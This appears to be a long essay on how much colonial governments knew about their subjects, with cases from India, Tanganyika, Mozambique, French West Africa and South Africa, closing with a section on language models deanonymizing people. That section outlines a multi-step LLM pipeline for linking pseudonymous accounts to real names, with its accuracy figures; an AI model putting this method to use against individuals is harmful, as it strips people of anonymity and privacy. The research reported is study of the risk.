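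Clerks and interpreters also had interests of their own. When the French introduced land titles in the Mekong Delta, few Vietnamese farmers could read the documents. The Vietnamese secretaries and interpreters who worked between them and the French could, so the titles that made land legible to French officials also gave these intermediaries more power. Some used the paperwork to become landlords of whole villages whose farmers thought they had cleared free common land. Others occasionally helped their compatriots through the new rules. In either case, the French official saw a title deed and had little idea what had happened in the village.

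The categories were also often crude. Before colonial rule in Kenya, Maasai herders who lost their livelihood could take refuge among neighbouring farmers and hunters, and the line between Maasai and Kikuyu was fluid. Colonial administrators treated tribes as fixed units, each with its own customary law. A form with a single space for "tribe" could not record a family that had moved between two. The error changed people's lives because officials enforced the boundaries they had drawn.

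Prejudice made this ignorance harder to correct. Leonard Woolf, who spent several years as a civil administrator in Ceylon before 1914, came to feel that ignorance and racial prejudice shut the British out of their subjects' lives. Bayly (1993) recounts in *Knowing the Country* that Woolf found the district offices, where the government kept its accumulated knowledge, to be "great monuments of official incompetence". When he tried to make them work faster, both British and Ceylonese staff protested loudly.

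Woolf nevertheless held on to the ideal of a lone officer who "knows the country" and governs well because his information is pure. The historian C. A. Bayly points out that this could not work, because the officer's information had to come from a local informant, agent or spy, whom the British thought untrustworthy by nature. An administrator who believed this could dismiss an accurate report as easily as a false one.

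Sometimes a government gave up knowledge it already had. In the late nineteenth century, officials in Natal and the Transkei, both later part of South Africa, built a working system in which Africans registered births and deaths among their own people. Most of the magistrates who ran it liked it. The state shut it down in the early 1920s after mostly unfounded accusations of corruption.

### British India and the rebellion of 1857

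The British did know something about the people they ruled in India, because they recruited networks of Indian spies and informants, which Bayly (1997) describes in *Empire and Information*. According to a review by Roque (2016), Bayly argues more broadly that the East India Company conquered the north Indian plains largely because it took over the information system of the states it was defeating. Mughal rulers had relied on *harkaras*, runners who carried messages and also spied, and *munshis*, scribes who wrote up the news. The Company hired both, and its best writers and agents earned around 300 rupees a month (Bayly 1993).

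Indian rulers had other sources that the Company could not hire. They knew their own nobles in detail, and they learned from people who shared their religion or were related to them. Some took wives from different regions partly to learn more about those regions. British officials lacked these connections, so they depended more heavily on paid agents whose loyalties they could not check. Bayly cites a Company file on Abdul Kader Khan, who accepted a land grant from the ruler of Awadh while working confidentially for the British representative at that ruler's court.

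Bayly supports his case by comparing the plains with the edges of British power. In Nepal and Burma, the British could not get inside the local information networks, and their campaigns and diplomacy were much less successful. Mountains, disease and stronger opponents could also explain some of this difference, so the comparison cannot show that intelligence alone decided the outcome.

After about 1830 the British in India relied less on the old informants and more on their own administration, with its standard categories and statistics. Roque describes this as a period when officials subordinated Indian knowledge to what they considered superior, "useful" knowledge. Bayly found, for example, that earlier legal documents mentioned people's caste only occasionally, but by the 1830s criminal cases always did. The new records let officials compare districts, but were less useful for learning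 what people in the bazaar were saying about the government.

Bayly argues that the British were most prone to wild beliefs about Indians where they knew least. Officials became convinced that secret fraternities of stranglers, known as Thugs, or gangs of well-poisoners were at work in places where the government had little reach. Bayly calls these scares "information panics" and reads them as signs of a weak state. They also suggest that the state's ignorance could endanger the people it was supposed to shelter, since a frightened official who cannot tell a pilgrim from a conspirator may punish both.

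In 1857 the Company's Indian soldiers mutinied and rebellion spread across much of northern India. The British failed to see it coming, and Bayly puts this down partly to their misreading of what their informants told them. The rebels' channels were not all hidden, either. In *All ears to the ground* (Times Higher Education, 1997), a review of Bayly's book, the historian David Arnold notes that they used the new postal service and printing presses as well as placards and proclamations.

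The rebellion is weaker evidence of how much the British knew about ordinary matters such as rents and harvests, because a government can know what every village owes and still misjudge how angry its soldiers are. In Roque's summary of Bayly, the British survived despite their ignorance because the electric telegraph let them call on communications far beyond India, which the rebels could not match. Arnold also thought that Bayly's version of the colonial encounter was "reassuringly civilised", and hard to reconcile with the hatred and crude repression that people reported at the time. Studying spies and scribes rather than floggings may lead a historian to see more dialogue.

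### States that counted a great deal

Other scholars have stressed how much colonial governments recorded. The anthropologist Bernard Cohn and his student Nicholas Dirks examined how the British used classification to conquer and rule India. Some scholars even treated caste as a European invention. Bayly argued instead that caste was an Indian idea that the British took over and altered for their own lists.

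Cohn's emphasis and Bayly's can both be right, because a classification can have effects even if it is inaccurate. Scott says an error in an official document can have more power, and for longer, than an unrecorded truth. If an official records the wrong caste or the wrong landowner, that record may decide a court case. *Seeing Like an African State in the Twentieth Century* (2022), a chapter on African censuses, argues that statistical records show what states "cared to find out". Extensive tax records are therefore good evidence that a government wanted tax, but not that it understood the taxpayers.

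Bayly's account of rule through Indian informants best fits the East India Company during its conquests, up to about 1830. Cohn's account fits the more bureaucratic government that followed, at least in the matters it chose to record. In much of Africa between the world wars, administrators had no information system like the one the Company had inherited, and too few staff to build a good one. Bayly expected southern Africa to differ from India because it had a larger white population and a more rigid racial ideology.

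Some foreign rulers, however, start with detailed records of the population. When Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940, it gained an exceptionally thorough population registry. In May 1941 the Amsterdam statistics office used the registry, business records and the compulsory registration of Jews to draw a map with one dot for every ten Jews in the city. The Nazis eventually deported 65,000 of the city's Jews. Scott stresses that the occupiers supplied the murderous purpose, but that Dutch records made it much easier to carry out.

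South Africa made the most ambitious attempt to build such a system for a subject population. The country had governed itself since 1910, so its rulers were a local white minority rather than officials sent from London. *Biometric State* (Breckenridge, 2014) traces South Africa's enthusiasm for fingerprints to links between Britain, India and the Witwatersrand goldfields. Breckenridge (2021) argues in *Documentary government and mathematical identification* that officials justified fingerprinting mainly as an alternative to written identification for Africans.

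By 1951, Africans in South Africa had to deal with 28 passes and forms. A 1952 law replaced them with a single "reference book", which held a person's tax receipts, work permissions and movements, along with a laminated identity card. A central bureau in Pretoria was to keep everyone's fingerprints and track changes. Africans called the book the *Dompas*, the stupid pass. *From Hubris to Chaos* (Breckenridge, 2002) covers the scheme's first two years.

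The registration scheme worked well for the government at first. Mobile teams registered workers at factories on a kind of production line, and by October 1953 about 400,000 had their books. Workers had to pay overdue tax before they could finish registering, so in the first eight months revenue in the districts covered rose by about £300,000 over the previous year. The police liked the books because they no longer had to understand a variety of documents or question the people carrying them. An officer could look through a man's book and arrest him for being in the wrong town without learning anything else about him.

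The central bureau was in trouble almost from the start. In 1952 its chief clerk, L. J. Lemmer, reported that one expert could reliably process no more than 30 sets of fingerprints a day. He calculated that the bureau would need 66 experts just to keep up with Africans turning sixteen. The bureau also planned to register about five million adults, which at Lemmer's rate would have taken another 66 experts about ten years. His superiors seem to have ignored the problem.

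Paperwork also soon overwhelmed the clerks. By May 1954 the records of tax payments and movements were at least a month behind, and they never caught up. Without current records, the bureau could not tell who owed tax or where a particular worker was. In three weeks that August it also had to deal with 17,000 court writs. About 3,000 people a month were applying to replace books that had been lost, abandoned or stolen, and clerks had to check each application against the original.

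The new system also left out information that had been useful to Africans. Eric Havemann, who managed African affairs for the city of Durban, objected that the book had no room for the terms of a work contract. His office handled 200 to 300 complaints a month from Africans who said their employers had broken such contracts, and he relied on the written terms to settle these disputes. The bureau replied that omitting the terms saved labour.

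Breckenridge calls the *Dompas* a complete failure in nearly every respect, which is a fair verdict on the plan for a central record of everyone. It was more effective as a way of controlling people in towns, because a policeman could act on the book in a worker's pocket even if the file in Pretoria was months out of date. In the countryside, where people were scattered and often on the move, registration slowed even as the government sent out more teams. By the end of February 1955 the teams had registered 1.3 million men, more than half of the 2.5 million that officials believed lived in the whole country. But they had covered only the Transvaal, a few districts of Natal and one or two towns in the Free State, so the officials had probably underestimated the total.

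## How much freedom did colonial subjects gain from being poorly known?

A man missing from the tax register, or listed in it as dead, might never have to pay. But his wife might have to pay for him, or he might escape one kind of forced work only by signing up for another. How much freedom people gained from official ignorance depended on how they used it, and on whether the government got its money and labour anyway.

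### Head tax in Njombe

Njombe was a highland district in southern Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania), which Britain took over from Germany after the First World War. *'Evading the Tax Collector'* (Chaula and Kangalawe, 2024) describes how people there dealt with the head tax. From 1928/29, every able-bodied man aged eighteen or over owed 8 shillings a year, and 2 more if he had more than one wife. Few people had crops or cattle to sell, so men earned the money on distant plantations and in mines. At least a fifth of the district's men were away working.

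So many men had gone that any absence was easy to believe. When a tax collector asked for a young man, the man's family would say he had gone to the town of Mbeya. The District Officer, the British official in charge, thought people said this to shield friends and relatives, but he could not easily tell whether a man had left or was hiding nearby. Some men did stay in a town until the collecting season ended. Others secretly crossed a poorly marked boundary into Songea district, where the tax was 5 shillings.

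Older men in Njombe had to be poor as well as old to win an exemption, so some hid their livestock. When officials asked an old man named Kinyamukono Kimbawala to pay in 1941, he said the cattle in his compound belonged to his sons.

Such stories were less likely to fool a chief or headman, who usually knew what land and animals each man had. But in 1934 the District Officer reported that headmen were taking bribes to declare taxpayers absent or dead. Six years later, 26 men allegedly gave a headman called Mwalawila 2 shillings each and some beer to warn them when to hide. The court messenger sent to fetch Mwalawila found him drinking with the defaulters, who ran away.

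British officials knew that evasion was common. The District Officer complained in 1934 that the typical defaulter "spends far more time in evading the collector" than he would need to earn the tax. But officials did not know how many men they ought to be taxing. The register for 1928/29 held 30,644 names, but the District Officer admitted that it was almost impossible to keep up to date and that hundreds of the names should not have been there. In 1931, 21,361 people paid, about 70 per cent of the number on that register, and in 1932 only 17,889 did, about 58 per cent. Evasion accounts for an unknown part of the gap, because the register was too long and many migrant workers had lost their jobs in the Depression.

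Some men gained a lot from being poorly known. One young man, Panda Ngoya, had never paid the tax until his chief arrested him in 1939. Other defaulters were punished. Paul Munyigule, who had missed three years, had to do hard labour on public works. Another man went to prison and then to compulsory work, which he deserted after five days. In Ukinga, one of the three parts of the district, chiefs tried to collect from the wives of men who had been away for more than a year, although the law exempted women. A wife might sell an animal or a hide to pay, and her husband would make up the rest when he returned.

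### Forced cotton in Mozambique

In Mozambique the Portuguese wanted labour even more than cash. The law obliged African men to work, and officials enforced it through *shibalo*, or forced labour on plantations, settler farms and public works. In the 1940s they extended the obligation to crops, requiring men and women in chosen areas to grow cotton and sell it to the company with the sole right to buy there. Portugal's imports of Mozambican cotton rose from 190 tonnes in 1930 to 39,718 tonnes in 1960.

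The historian Allen Isaacman, working with Mozambican colleagues, found that growers rarely refused openly to plant. *Proletarianisation, Agency and Changing Rural Livelihoods* (O'Laughlin, 2001) recounts the boldest exception Isaacman found. At Buzi in 1947, several thousand women refused to take cotton seed, but they lost. Many had husbands or sons on the nearby sugar plantations, and they said that with the men away they had no time for cotton.

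Growers did better when they made the land look unsuitable for cotton. Some parboiled the seed before planting so that the crop would fail. Others left the old plants standing after harvest, which lowered the next year's yield. A state cotton board decided which areas suited the crop, and it might withdraw from an area after a run of poor harvests. A consultant had reported in 1926 that natural conditions for cotton in Mozambique were poor, so an official looking at a thin field had good reason to blame the soil. He could see that the crop had failed and who had grown it, but he could not easily tell why it had failed.

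Officials were also often too far away to watch growers. In 1946 the administrator of one northern district noted that the company's overseer lived 50 kilometres from the cotton fields, and that neither of them had transport. The administration responded by moving fields into rows along roads and tracks, where overseers could climb a tree and watch many growers at once. People from Netia, in the north, remembered working on these tracks from five in the morning until five in the evening, first on cotton and then on food, while headmen, company agents and police watched them. Yields still stayed low, partly because cotton was planted on the same land every year without letting it rest, and perhaps also because of sabotage.

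O'Laughlin doubts that any of this amounted to escape. If the board struck an area off the cotton list, the people there could be exploited in other ways, such as by being recruited for the tea plantations. Men avoided *shibalo* by signing contracts with South African mines. A few obtained a card that recognised them as commercial farmers and exempted them from forced labour. They then relied more on the work of their wives and younger relatives, or hired poorer neighbours. Evasion helped turn rural Mozambicans into buyers and sellers of labour, though few of them had intended this.

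She also takes up two Marxist complaints about the literature on resistance, including Scott's work. Marxists object that it overlooks differences among peasants, some of whom exploited others, and that it treats mere coping as resistance. She thinks both complaints are fair if the question is how revolutions come about. They have less force when the question is how much freedom people had. A man who chose a mine over a settler's farm was still a badly paid labourer under white rule, but he earned more and had some say over where he went. Isaacman had complained that scholars who wrote only about what cotton did to Mozambicans portrayed the growers as mere victims.

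### Flight

People could also leave. France conscripted soldiers in its West African colonies and charged a head tax. In the neighbouring Gold Coast (now Ghana), the British army took volunteers, and the government had given up trying to impose a head tax. Cogneau and Mo (2024), in *Enforcing Colonial Rule*, cite seasonal migration from Ivory Coast and Upper Volta to the Gold Coast as one of the main ways men avoided the French draft. The historian A. I. Asiwaju called these journeys a form of revolt. Leaving worked even when French officials knew that a man was picking cocoa in the Gold Coast, because they could not send a policeman there after him.

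Crossing a border usually meant entering another colony. Administrators in southern Mozambique reported that in 1939 and 1940 people burned their huts and crossed into Swaziland or South Africa to avoid growing cotton. Those who fled northern Mozambique went to Malawi, Zambia and Tanzania, where other colonial governments limited the land they could use.

Scott makes the most ambitious version of the argument from flight, describing the hill peoples of Southeast Asia as descendants of runaways from the valley kingdoms. An army that knew where a hill village was might still take weeks to reach it and find little to seize. Scott thought his thesis made little sense for the period after the Second World War, because roads, aircraft and telephones had removed much of the protection of distance.

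Historians have questioned how much of hill life can be explained by flight from states. Victor Lieberman pointed to the interior of Borneo, where people also farmed shifting plots and lived in small, loosely organised groups, although no powerful lowland state was pressing on them. If such a life arises without a state to flee, its presence in the hills of Burma or Laos is weak evidence of escape. Tom Brass, a Marxist critic, argued that people went uphill because others had forced them off valley land, and that the lowland state could still reach them there. Few hill peoples left written reasons for moving, so Scott had to infer their motives from how they lived, much as he had inferred the motives of rice thieves in Sedaka, and the same way of life can have other causes.

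### What the French actually collected

Stories about evaders come from the people who noticed them, and they don't show whether evasion made much difference to the state. To measure this, Cogneau and Mo assembled district-level figures on conscription and head tax between 1919 and 1949 for six of the eight colonies of French West Africa: Senegal, Guinea, Ivory Coast, Dahomey (now Benin), French Sudan (now Mali) and Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso). They left out Mauritania and Niger, where most people were nomads and France ruled differently.

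The draft began each autumn, when the war minister in Paris decided how many West African soldiers he wanted. Officials divided that number among the colonies and then the districts. With the help of chiefs, the district administrator drew up a list of men aged about twenty and summoned them for a medical examination. The drafting board took some volunteers and then held a lottery among the remaining fit men, and those who lost served for three years.

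| Stage of the yearly draft | Men in an average district |
|---|---|
| On the administrator's list | 2,496 |
| Stayed away | 498 |
| Examined and found fit | 438 |
| Quota | 147 |
| Drafted by lottery | 111 |
| Volunteered | 27 |
| Absentees from earlier years, caught and drafted | 8 |

*Source: Cogneau and Mo. Averages over 903 yearly district records.*

About a fifth of the men stayed away, and in some years and colonies the share reached 40 per cent. Yet the districts filled 99.4 per cent of their quotas on average, and came within a few per cent of the target in more than nine cases out of ten.

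The averages in the table suggest that around 1,800 of the 2,496 men on the list, nearly three-quarters, could have stayed away before the district ran short. The doctors passed 438 of the roughly 2,000 men who appeared, or about 22 per cent. At that rate the board needed to examine only about 670 men to find 147 fit ones, although it would then have had to draft every fit man it saw.

Evading a quota was very different from hiding grain, because the state could replace the evader with someone else. A farmer in Kedah who kept back two sacks of tithe rice reduced the collector's take by two sacks. But when a young man in Guinea hid from the drafting board, the board drew another name, and the French army got just as many men. He avoided three years of service and made the men who had turned up more likely to be drafted.

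### Estimating who paid

Measuring tax evasion was harder, because nobody knew how many people should have paid. Cogneau and Mo estimated the number with a model of each colony's population. They used the total population in 1960, along with birth and infant death rates for 1950 and 1960, to reconstruct how many people of each age had been alive in every year back to 1914. They multiplied the number of people old enough to owe the tax by the rate in force, and compared the result with what the district had collected.

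Suppose a district had 10,000 people of taxable age and each owed 16 francs. Full payment would bring in 160,000 francs, so if the treasury received 136,000, the compliance rate was 85 per cent.

That was also the study's average across districts. Cogneau and Mo write in their introduction that revenue was always above 80 per cent of the theoretical amount, even on their most cautious assumptions, but their own figures for some colonies are lower. Ivory Coast, Guinea and Upper Volta averaged over 90 per cent, French Sudan about 80, Senegal 77 and Dahomey 66. In a tenth of the district records, the rate was 58 per cent or lower.

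These percentages depend on population figures that Cogneau and Mo reconstructed from much later data. If more people were alive in 1925 than the model estimates, then more of them were avoiding the tax. Cogneau and Mo ran a high and a low version to allow for this, and in both, evasion in most places cost France a modest share of the head tax.

### How a poorly informed state did it

The French administration could collect taxes without a list of taxpayers. For much of the period, most of its tax rolls gave only a village's estimated number of taxpayers and the name of its chief. The district administrator multiplied that number by the tax rate and told the chief to bring the money. Chiefs received a small wage and a share of what they collected, together about 6 per cent of the head tax.

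France in effect bought the use of the chief's knowledge without acquiring it. The administrator could not have said which young man had sold a goat or come home from the coast with wages, but the chief could find out. The arrangement also means the compliance figures describe districts, not individuals. If one man slipped away and the chief forced his neighbours to pay his share, the district would still appear to have paid in full. Personal evasion may have been well above 15 per cent, with other Africans paying the difference.

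The French also kept many of their demands low enough for people to meet. The yearly quota seldom exceeded a tenth of the twenty-year-old men in a colony. The average head tax equalled about nine days of an average adult's income, on top of compulsory unpaid labour. Administrators charged more near ports and railways, where people had more cash, but the rate was flat within each district, so the tax was hardest on the poorest people.

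People protested openly when governors raised taxes. Cogneau and Mo compared changes in the tax rate with the unrest that governors recorded in their political reports. A 10 per cent rise in the tax was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in the chance of a tax protest, which was usually about 8 per cent. The link is less certain when the comparison is limited to districts in the same colony and year, partly because governors tended to raise rates across a whole colony at once. Tax protests were most common during the Depression, after several years of steep tax increases. In 1933 more than a fifth of districts had one. Payment also fell, and governors left the average rate almost unchanged for the next three years.

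Conscription provoked much less open protest than taxation. Recruitment had set off serious revolts during the First World War, but afterwards young men mostly resisted by failing to appear, and increases in the quota did not lead to more protest. A tax rise affected everyone in a district, whereas a larger quota affected only a few dozen more families.

### Chiefs who kept some of the money

British colonies relied on chiefs too, and gave some of them more power than others. In *How Africans Shaped British Colonial Institutions*, Bolt and Gardner compare African local governments in Nigeria, the Gold Coast, Kenya and Nyasaland (now Malawi), using surveys that district officers filled in around 1948. These governments, which the British called Native Authorities, ran courts, schools and clinics. They paid for them with local taxes, fees and, in two of the colonies, a share of the central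 government's direct tax.

The average Native Authority raised 39 pence a head. Those with cash crops or railway stations raised more, as did those with more control over their own affairs. After adjusting for crops, railways and distance from a city, an authority that wrote its own budget raised about 17 pence more per head than one whose budget the district officer drew up. Revenue was about 12 pence higher where the chief had come to office by the customary route rather than by British appointment.

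Bolt and Gardner note that causation could run either way, since the British may have given more freedom to authorities that already collected well. Their figures also measure money raised, not the share of people who paid. The figures still show that more autonomy for a chief could mean less for villagers. Where a Native Authority had wide powers and an accepted leader, British officials could know very little about the households under it, yet those households might pay more.

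*Tax compliance under indirect rule in British Africa* (Bolt and Gardner, 2018), an earlier paper on the same surveys, reviews research on why people pay taxes. Models in which a taxpayer weighs the gain from cheating against the chance of punishment predict more cheating than researchers observe. People also pay because they get something for the money, think others are paying, or would face their neighbours' disapproval if they didn't. The earlier calculation about hidden rice is therefore incomplete, since it considered only the odds of an inspection. In much of northern Nigeria, officials set a lump sum for each village and the men divided it according to wealth, so someone who hid his cattle passed part of his tax to people who knew him.

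Some taxpayers preferred to argue with the government about how it spent their taxes. In 1935 the Kavirondo Taxpayers' Welfare Association in Kenya complained to a British inquiry that about £250,000 a year left its province in hut and poll tax and that very little came back. It asked for Africans to have more control over spending, and for any taxpayer who wanted one to have a printed copy of the approved budget, so that taxpayers could see what the government planned to do with their money.

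### What it cost to be unknown

A person the state could not identify also had trouble proving anything to it. In Njombe a man had to carry a ticket showing that he had paid his tax. In 1939 two men from the district who had paid asked the manager of a sisal plantation in Kilosa for their tickets before they left, because travelling without one was dangerous. An old man with no property likewise needed an official to examine his circumstances, since chiefs could only recommend tax exemptions.

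If officials overcounted a village's population, it could also end up paying for people who did not exist. In Guinea and Upper Volta before the Second World War, the estimated compliance rate sometimes rose above 100 per cent. Errors in the data may explain this, but Cogneau and Mo think it more likely that French administrators had overestimated the population of some villages and demanded too much from their chiefs.

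French officials also did not adjust their demands when a district had a terrible year. In 1938, after several dry years, a severe drought struck 13 of the 88 districts in the study. These were among the poorest districts and had always paid lower tax rates, but the gap between their rates and everyone else's did not widen. When export crop prices collapsed in the Depression, the districts that grew those crops got no special relief. Officials set recruitment quotas by population, with almost no regard for local conditions.

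This may not have been due to ignorance, since the study cannot show that governors were unaware of the drought. Cogneau and Mo found no sign that drought or falling crop prices led to more protest, and suggest that officials may have felt little need to respond. If so, better rainfall records would not have lowered anyone's tax, because being known helps people only when their ruler cares what happens to them or fears what they might do.

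In Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), some politicians did want to help. Staniland, in *Legibility as a Weapon of the Weak*, quotes the historian James Manor on the years after independence in 1948. The British had long been reluctant to gather the kind of information about ordinary people that they routinely collected in India, and a severe lack of statistics held the new government back when it tried to help the poor. Ten years later, its leaders still had no adequate picture of rural life across the island, and even left-wing politicians had not tried to find out how bad landlessness was.

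The pressure for better records eventually came from below, as part of demands for land reform. A government cannot give land to the landless until it knows who they are and who owns the fields. Staniland's title reverses Scott's phrase to bring out this irony. The piece is a short commentary on one passage of Manor's book, so it cannot show how much more the poor would have received if the British had kept better records. But it fits what the two sisal workers wanted. Whether people have reason to be on a state's books or stay off them depends on whether they hope to claim something from it or expect only demands.

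### When officials found out

Colonial subjects sometimes lost their autonomy when officials learned what was going on, as we would expect if it rested on ignorance. In 1939 five old men in Njombe refused to pay, claiming to be poor. Their chief investigated, found that they had cattle and goats, and reported them to the District Officer. A few years earlier the same office had begun cancelling old men's exemptions after discovering that many of the holders owned considerable livestock. On the Mozambican cotton tracks, growers could no longer slip away to their food plots once an overseer could see them. In these cases people relied on a lie or on being unwatched for a while, and the authorities had enough power nearby to act as soon as they knew.

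Elsewhere, knowing who was evading tax made very little difference. In the same year that he caught the five old men, Chief Pangamahuti complained that all the elderly people living along one border had moved into Uhehe, where the government did not tax the old. He knew who they were and where they had gone, but they were outside his area, so he could only propose that Uhehe tax them too. Another Njombe chief reported the names of two men who openly fought off the collectors every year, but he had to ask the government for help. In northern Mozambique, a chief called Namcaoma led his people up a mountain to escape taxes and forced labour. The Portuguese plainly knew where they were, since they attacked them repeatedly, but the community is said to have held out almost until the end of colonial rule. O'Laughlin warns that the story has become something of a national myth and that few such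 flights lasted.

Officials also overlooked things that did them no harm. Women in the Mozambican cotton fields sang songs mocking their overseers, including one that compared the overseer to a monkey. A woman from Cabo Delgado told Isaacman that chiefs, overseers and police who understood the words often let them pass as long as the women kept working. French recruiters likewise caught fewer of the absentees from earlier years when the army wanted fewer men. Their information about those men was no worse than before, but they needed them less.

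Open bargaining could win more than hiding did, but it was far riskier. In the Pare District of north-eastern Tanganyika, the British introduced a graduated tax known as *mbiru* in the early 1940s. In 1945 thousands of men left home and gathered at the district headquarters, determined to stay until the government withdrew the tax. The government knew where they were, and it abolished the tax the following year. In Mueda, in northern Mozambique, growers and nationalists also presented their demands in public. Officials arrested the speakers, and when the crowd protested, the administrator ordered his men to fire, killing hundreds by O'Laughlin's account.

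The evidence therefore supports only the weaker version of the claim that colonial subjects owed their autonomy to officials' ignorance. That ignorance most helped individuals who needed an official to believe something false, such as that a son had gone to Mbeya or that the soil would not grow cotton. It helped whole communities much less. France could fill its quotas and collect most of its tax without knowing who lived in a village, and the people who kept the most from it were often protected by a border or a mountain. Much of the remaining freedom existed because governments demanded less than they could have taken, or backed down when people resisted openly.

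The colonial government was only partly ignorant of its subjects. The District Officer in Njombe did not know that 26 men were hiding from him, but their headman did, and he had charged them 2 shillings each to keep quiet. The men stayed free because the government relied for its information on the headman, who drank with them. A ruler that could watch the village itself would not need to ask the headman, so paying him would no longer protect them.

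## What can AI systems now find out about a person?

A colonial official who wanted to know who was hiding from the tax collector had to ask someone in the village. Today, much of what people do leaves a record that an official can consult instead, such as a message, a card payment or a few seconds of camera footage. But a government can hold records and learn little from them, as happened at the fingerprint bureau in Pretoria when its clerks fell behind with their files.

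Digital surveillance had the same problem. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that the US National Security Agency struggled to show Congress any results after Edward Snowden exposed its mass collection of data in 2013. The agency had spent billions of dollars gathering far more data than it could analyse, and could point to only one case, a donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. London likewise has cameras everywhere, but hardly anyone watches the footage.

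Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do much of this reading. They work directly on ordinary prose, and many also process speech and images. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether a person or an AI had written each document in a large collection. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, which averaged about 750 words each. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read 1,000 of them. At $20 an hour, the reading alone would cost $1,000.

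### Records without forms

AI systems' ability to read large amounts of text also changes what a record can contain. The officials Scott describes kept simplified records of people's lives because a clerk could add up baskets of rice but not thousands of descriptions of a harvest. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) starts from Scott's idea of legibility and argues that language models can loosen this constraint.

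Kommers and colleagues borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between thin description, which gives facts or figures without context, and thick description, which explains what an act means to the people involved. Their main example is the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous waters in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A ledger of these trades would make them look pointless. An anthropologist could explain that the objects were symbols of achievement and standing, but no institution could employ enough anthropologists to write such an account of everybody. Kommers and colleagues propose that language models could do part of this work.

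One concrete proposal builds on qualitative coding, a method from the social sciences. A researcher studying angry posts might write a paragraph describing how people's punctuation changes when they are enraged, then score each post from 0 to 3 against that description. An AI system could write a suitable definition for each new situation and apply it to every post, while human coders checked a sample.

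This method still simplifies, because it ends in a number, but it does so later and the original words can stay on file. The bureau in Pretoria left the terms of work contracts out of the reference book, so nobody could recover them from the book later. A government that keeps the full text of people's messages can go back to them years later with a question no one had thought of when it collected them.

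Kommers and colleagues hoped that hospitals, schools and social media companies would use such methods to learn what matters to people, but they also described several ways this could go badly. The system might misread people by applying one culture's standards everywhere, and this would be harder to notice because the system would seem to respect each person's context. It might also work well but serve a bad government. They pointed out that the state in Orwell's *1984* needed legions of spies and informants to punish "thoughtcrime", but a state with enough personal data and automated interpretation could manage without them. They also discussed the philosopher Karen Barad's view that making something legible changes it, since people may come to fit the categories used to describe them. Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, so it gives no error rate for a machine's account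 of what a person meant.

### Facts that nobody stated

Researchers have measured how well models can work out simpler facts, such as where someone lives. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post in which someone complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a crowded mall before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), and paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. The writer names no country, but the details point to Qatar. The writer also mentions coming home from school in 2010, which gives a rough idea of their age.

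A system called AutoProfiler uses four language-model agents to collect details like these from people's pseudonymous accounts. Its developers reported an accuracy of 85 to 92 per cent, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). So 8 to 15 of every hundred details were wrong, and the more details a profile contains, the more likely it is to include an error. If each of five details has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all five will be right only 59 per cent of the time. An official who trusted every line would often be mistaken about something, but might still know enough to find the person.

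### From an account to a name

Lermen and colleagues tested that next step. They collected the Hacker News accounts of 338 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles on the forum, which is popular with programmers. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, web links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent that could search the web then tried to identify each person.

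The agent was looking for 338 people. It named 251 and got 226 of them right. Its precision, the share of its answers that were correct, was 90 per cent. Its recall, the share of all 338 people that it correctly named, was 67 per cent. A system that answers only when it is nearly certain will have high precision and low recall. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

For larger tests they built a system with four steps. A language model first extracts revealing details from each person's posts. The system then converts these details into lists of numbers so that it can quickly find the most similar profiles among thousands. Another model compares the most likely candidates and picks one or none. Finally, the system estimates how likely each match is to be correct, and the user sets the level of confidence required to give a name.

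In one test, the system searched some 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. It found 45 per cent of them, with 99 per cent of its matches correct. At the same precision, an older method, adapted from an attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1 per cent. In the best result across all the experiments, the system found 68 per cent of the people with 90 per cent of its matches correct, while the best method without language models found almost none.

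A larger pool of candidates gave people only modest protection. At 90 per cent precision, recall in the LinkedIn test fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000. Saying little protected people much better. In another test, the system tried to match people's posts in Reddit's main film forum with their posts in five smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. It found 3 per cent of those who had mentioned a single film in both places, but 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

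In these tests every person had a match somewhere in the pool, which a police force searching real accounts could not assume. Let *m* be the share of accounts that have a match. Of those, the system matches a share *r* to the right person and a share *w* to the wrong one. It also attaches a name to a share *f* of the accounts that have no match at all. Its precision is then

*mr* / (*mr* + *mw* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

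Suppose that *r* is 60 per cent, *w* is 5 per cent and *f* is 1 per cent. If every account has a match, precision is 92 per cent. If only one account in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 37 per cent, so most of the system's identifications are wrong. The user can raise precision by having the system answer less often. Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could keep precision at 90 per cent and still find about 9 per cent of the people who could be found.

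Lermen and colleagues also warn that their recall figures may be too high, because people who link their accounts to their real names probably take less care than people who are hiding. They argue that the rate of false accusations should carry over better to real accounts. Their only test on people who were meant to stay anonymous used interviews with 125 scientists, published by the AI company Anthropic. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and named 11. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right but could not be certain.

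### One text and no search

The most recent models can sometimes name a writer without searching. In April 2026, The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* described how Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished drafts, including writing from high school. Desai and colleagues then measured how common this is by giving models a single text and asking who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of possible authors or writing samples for comparison, so they could use only what they had learned in training.

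Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The conference never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them, so no model could have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it the conference's public list of reviewers raised this to 76 per cent.

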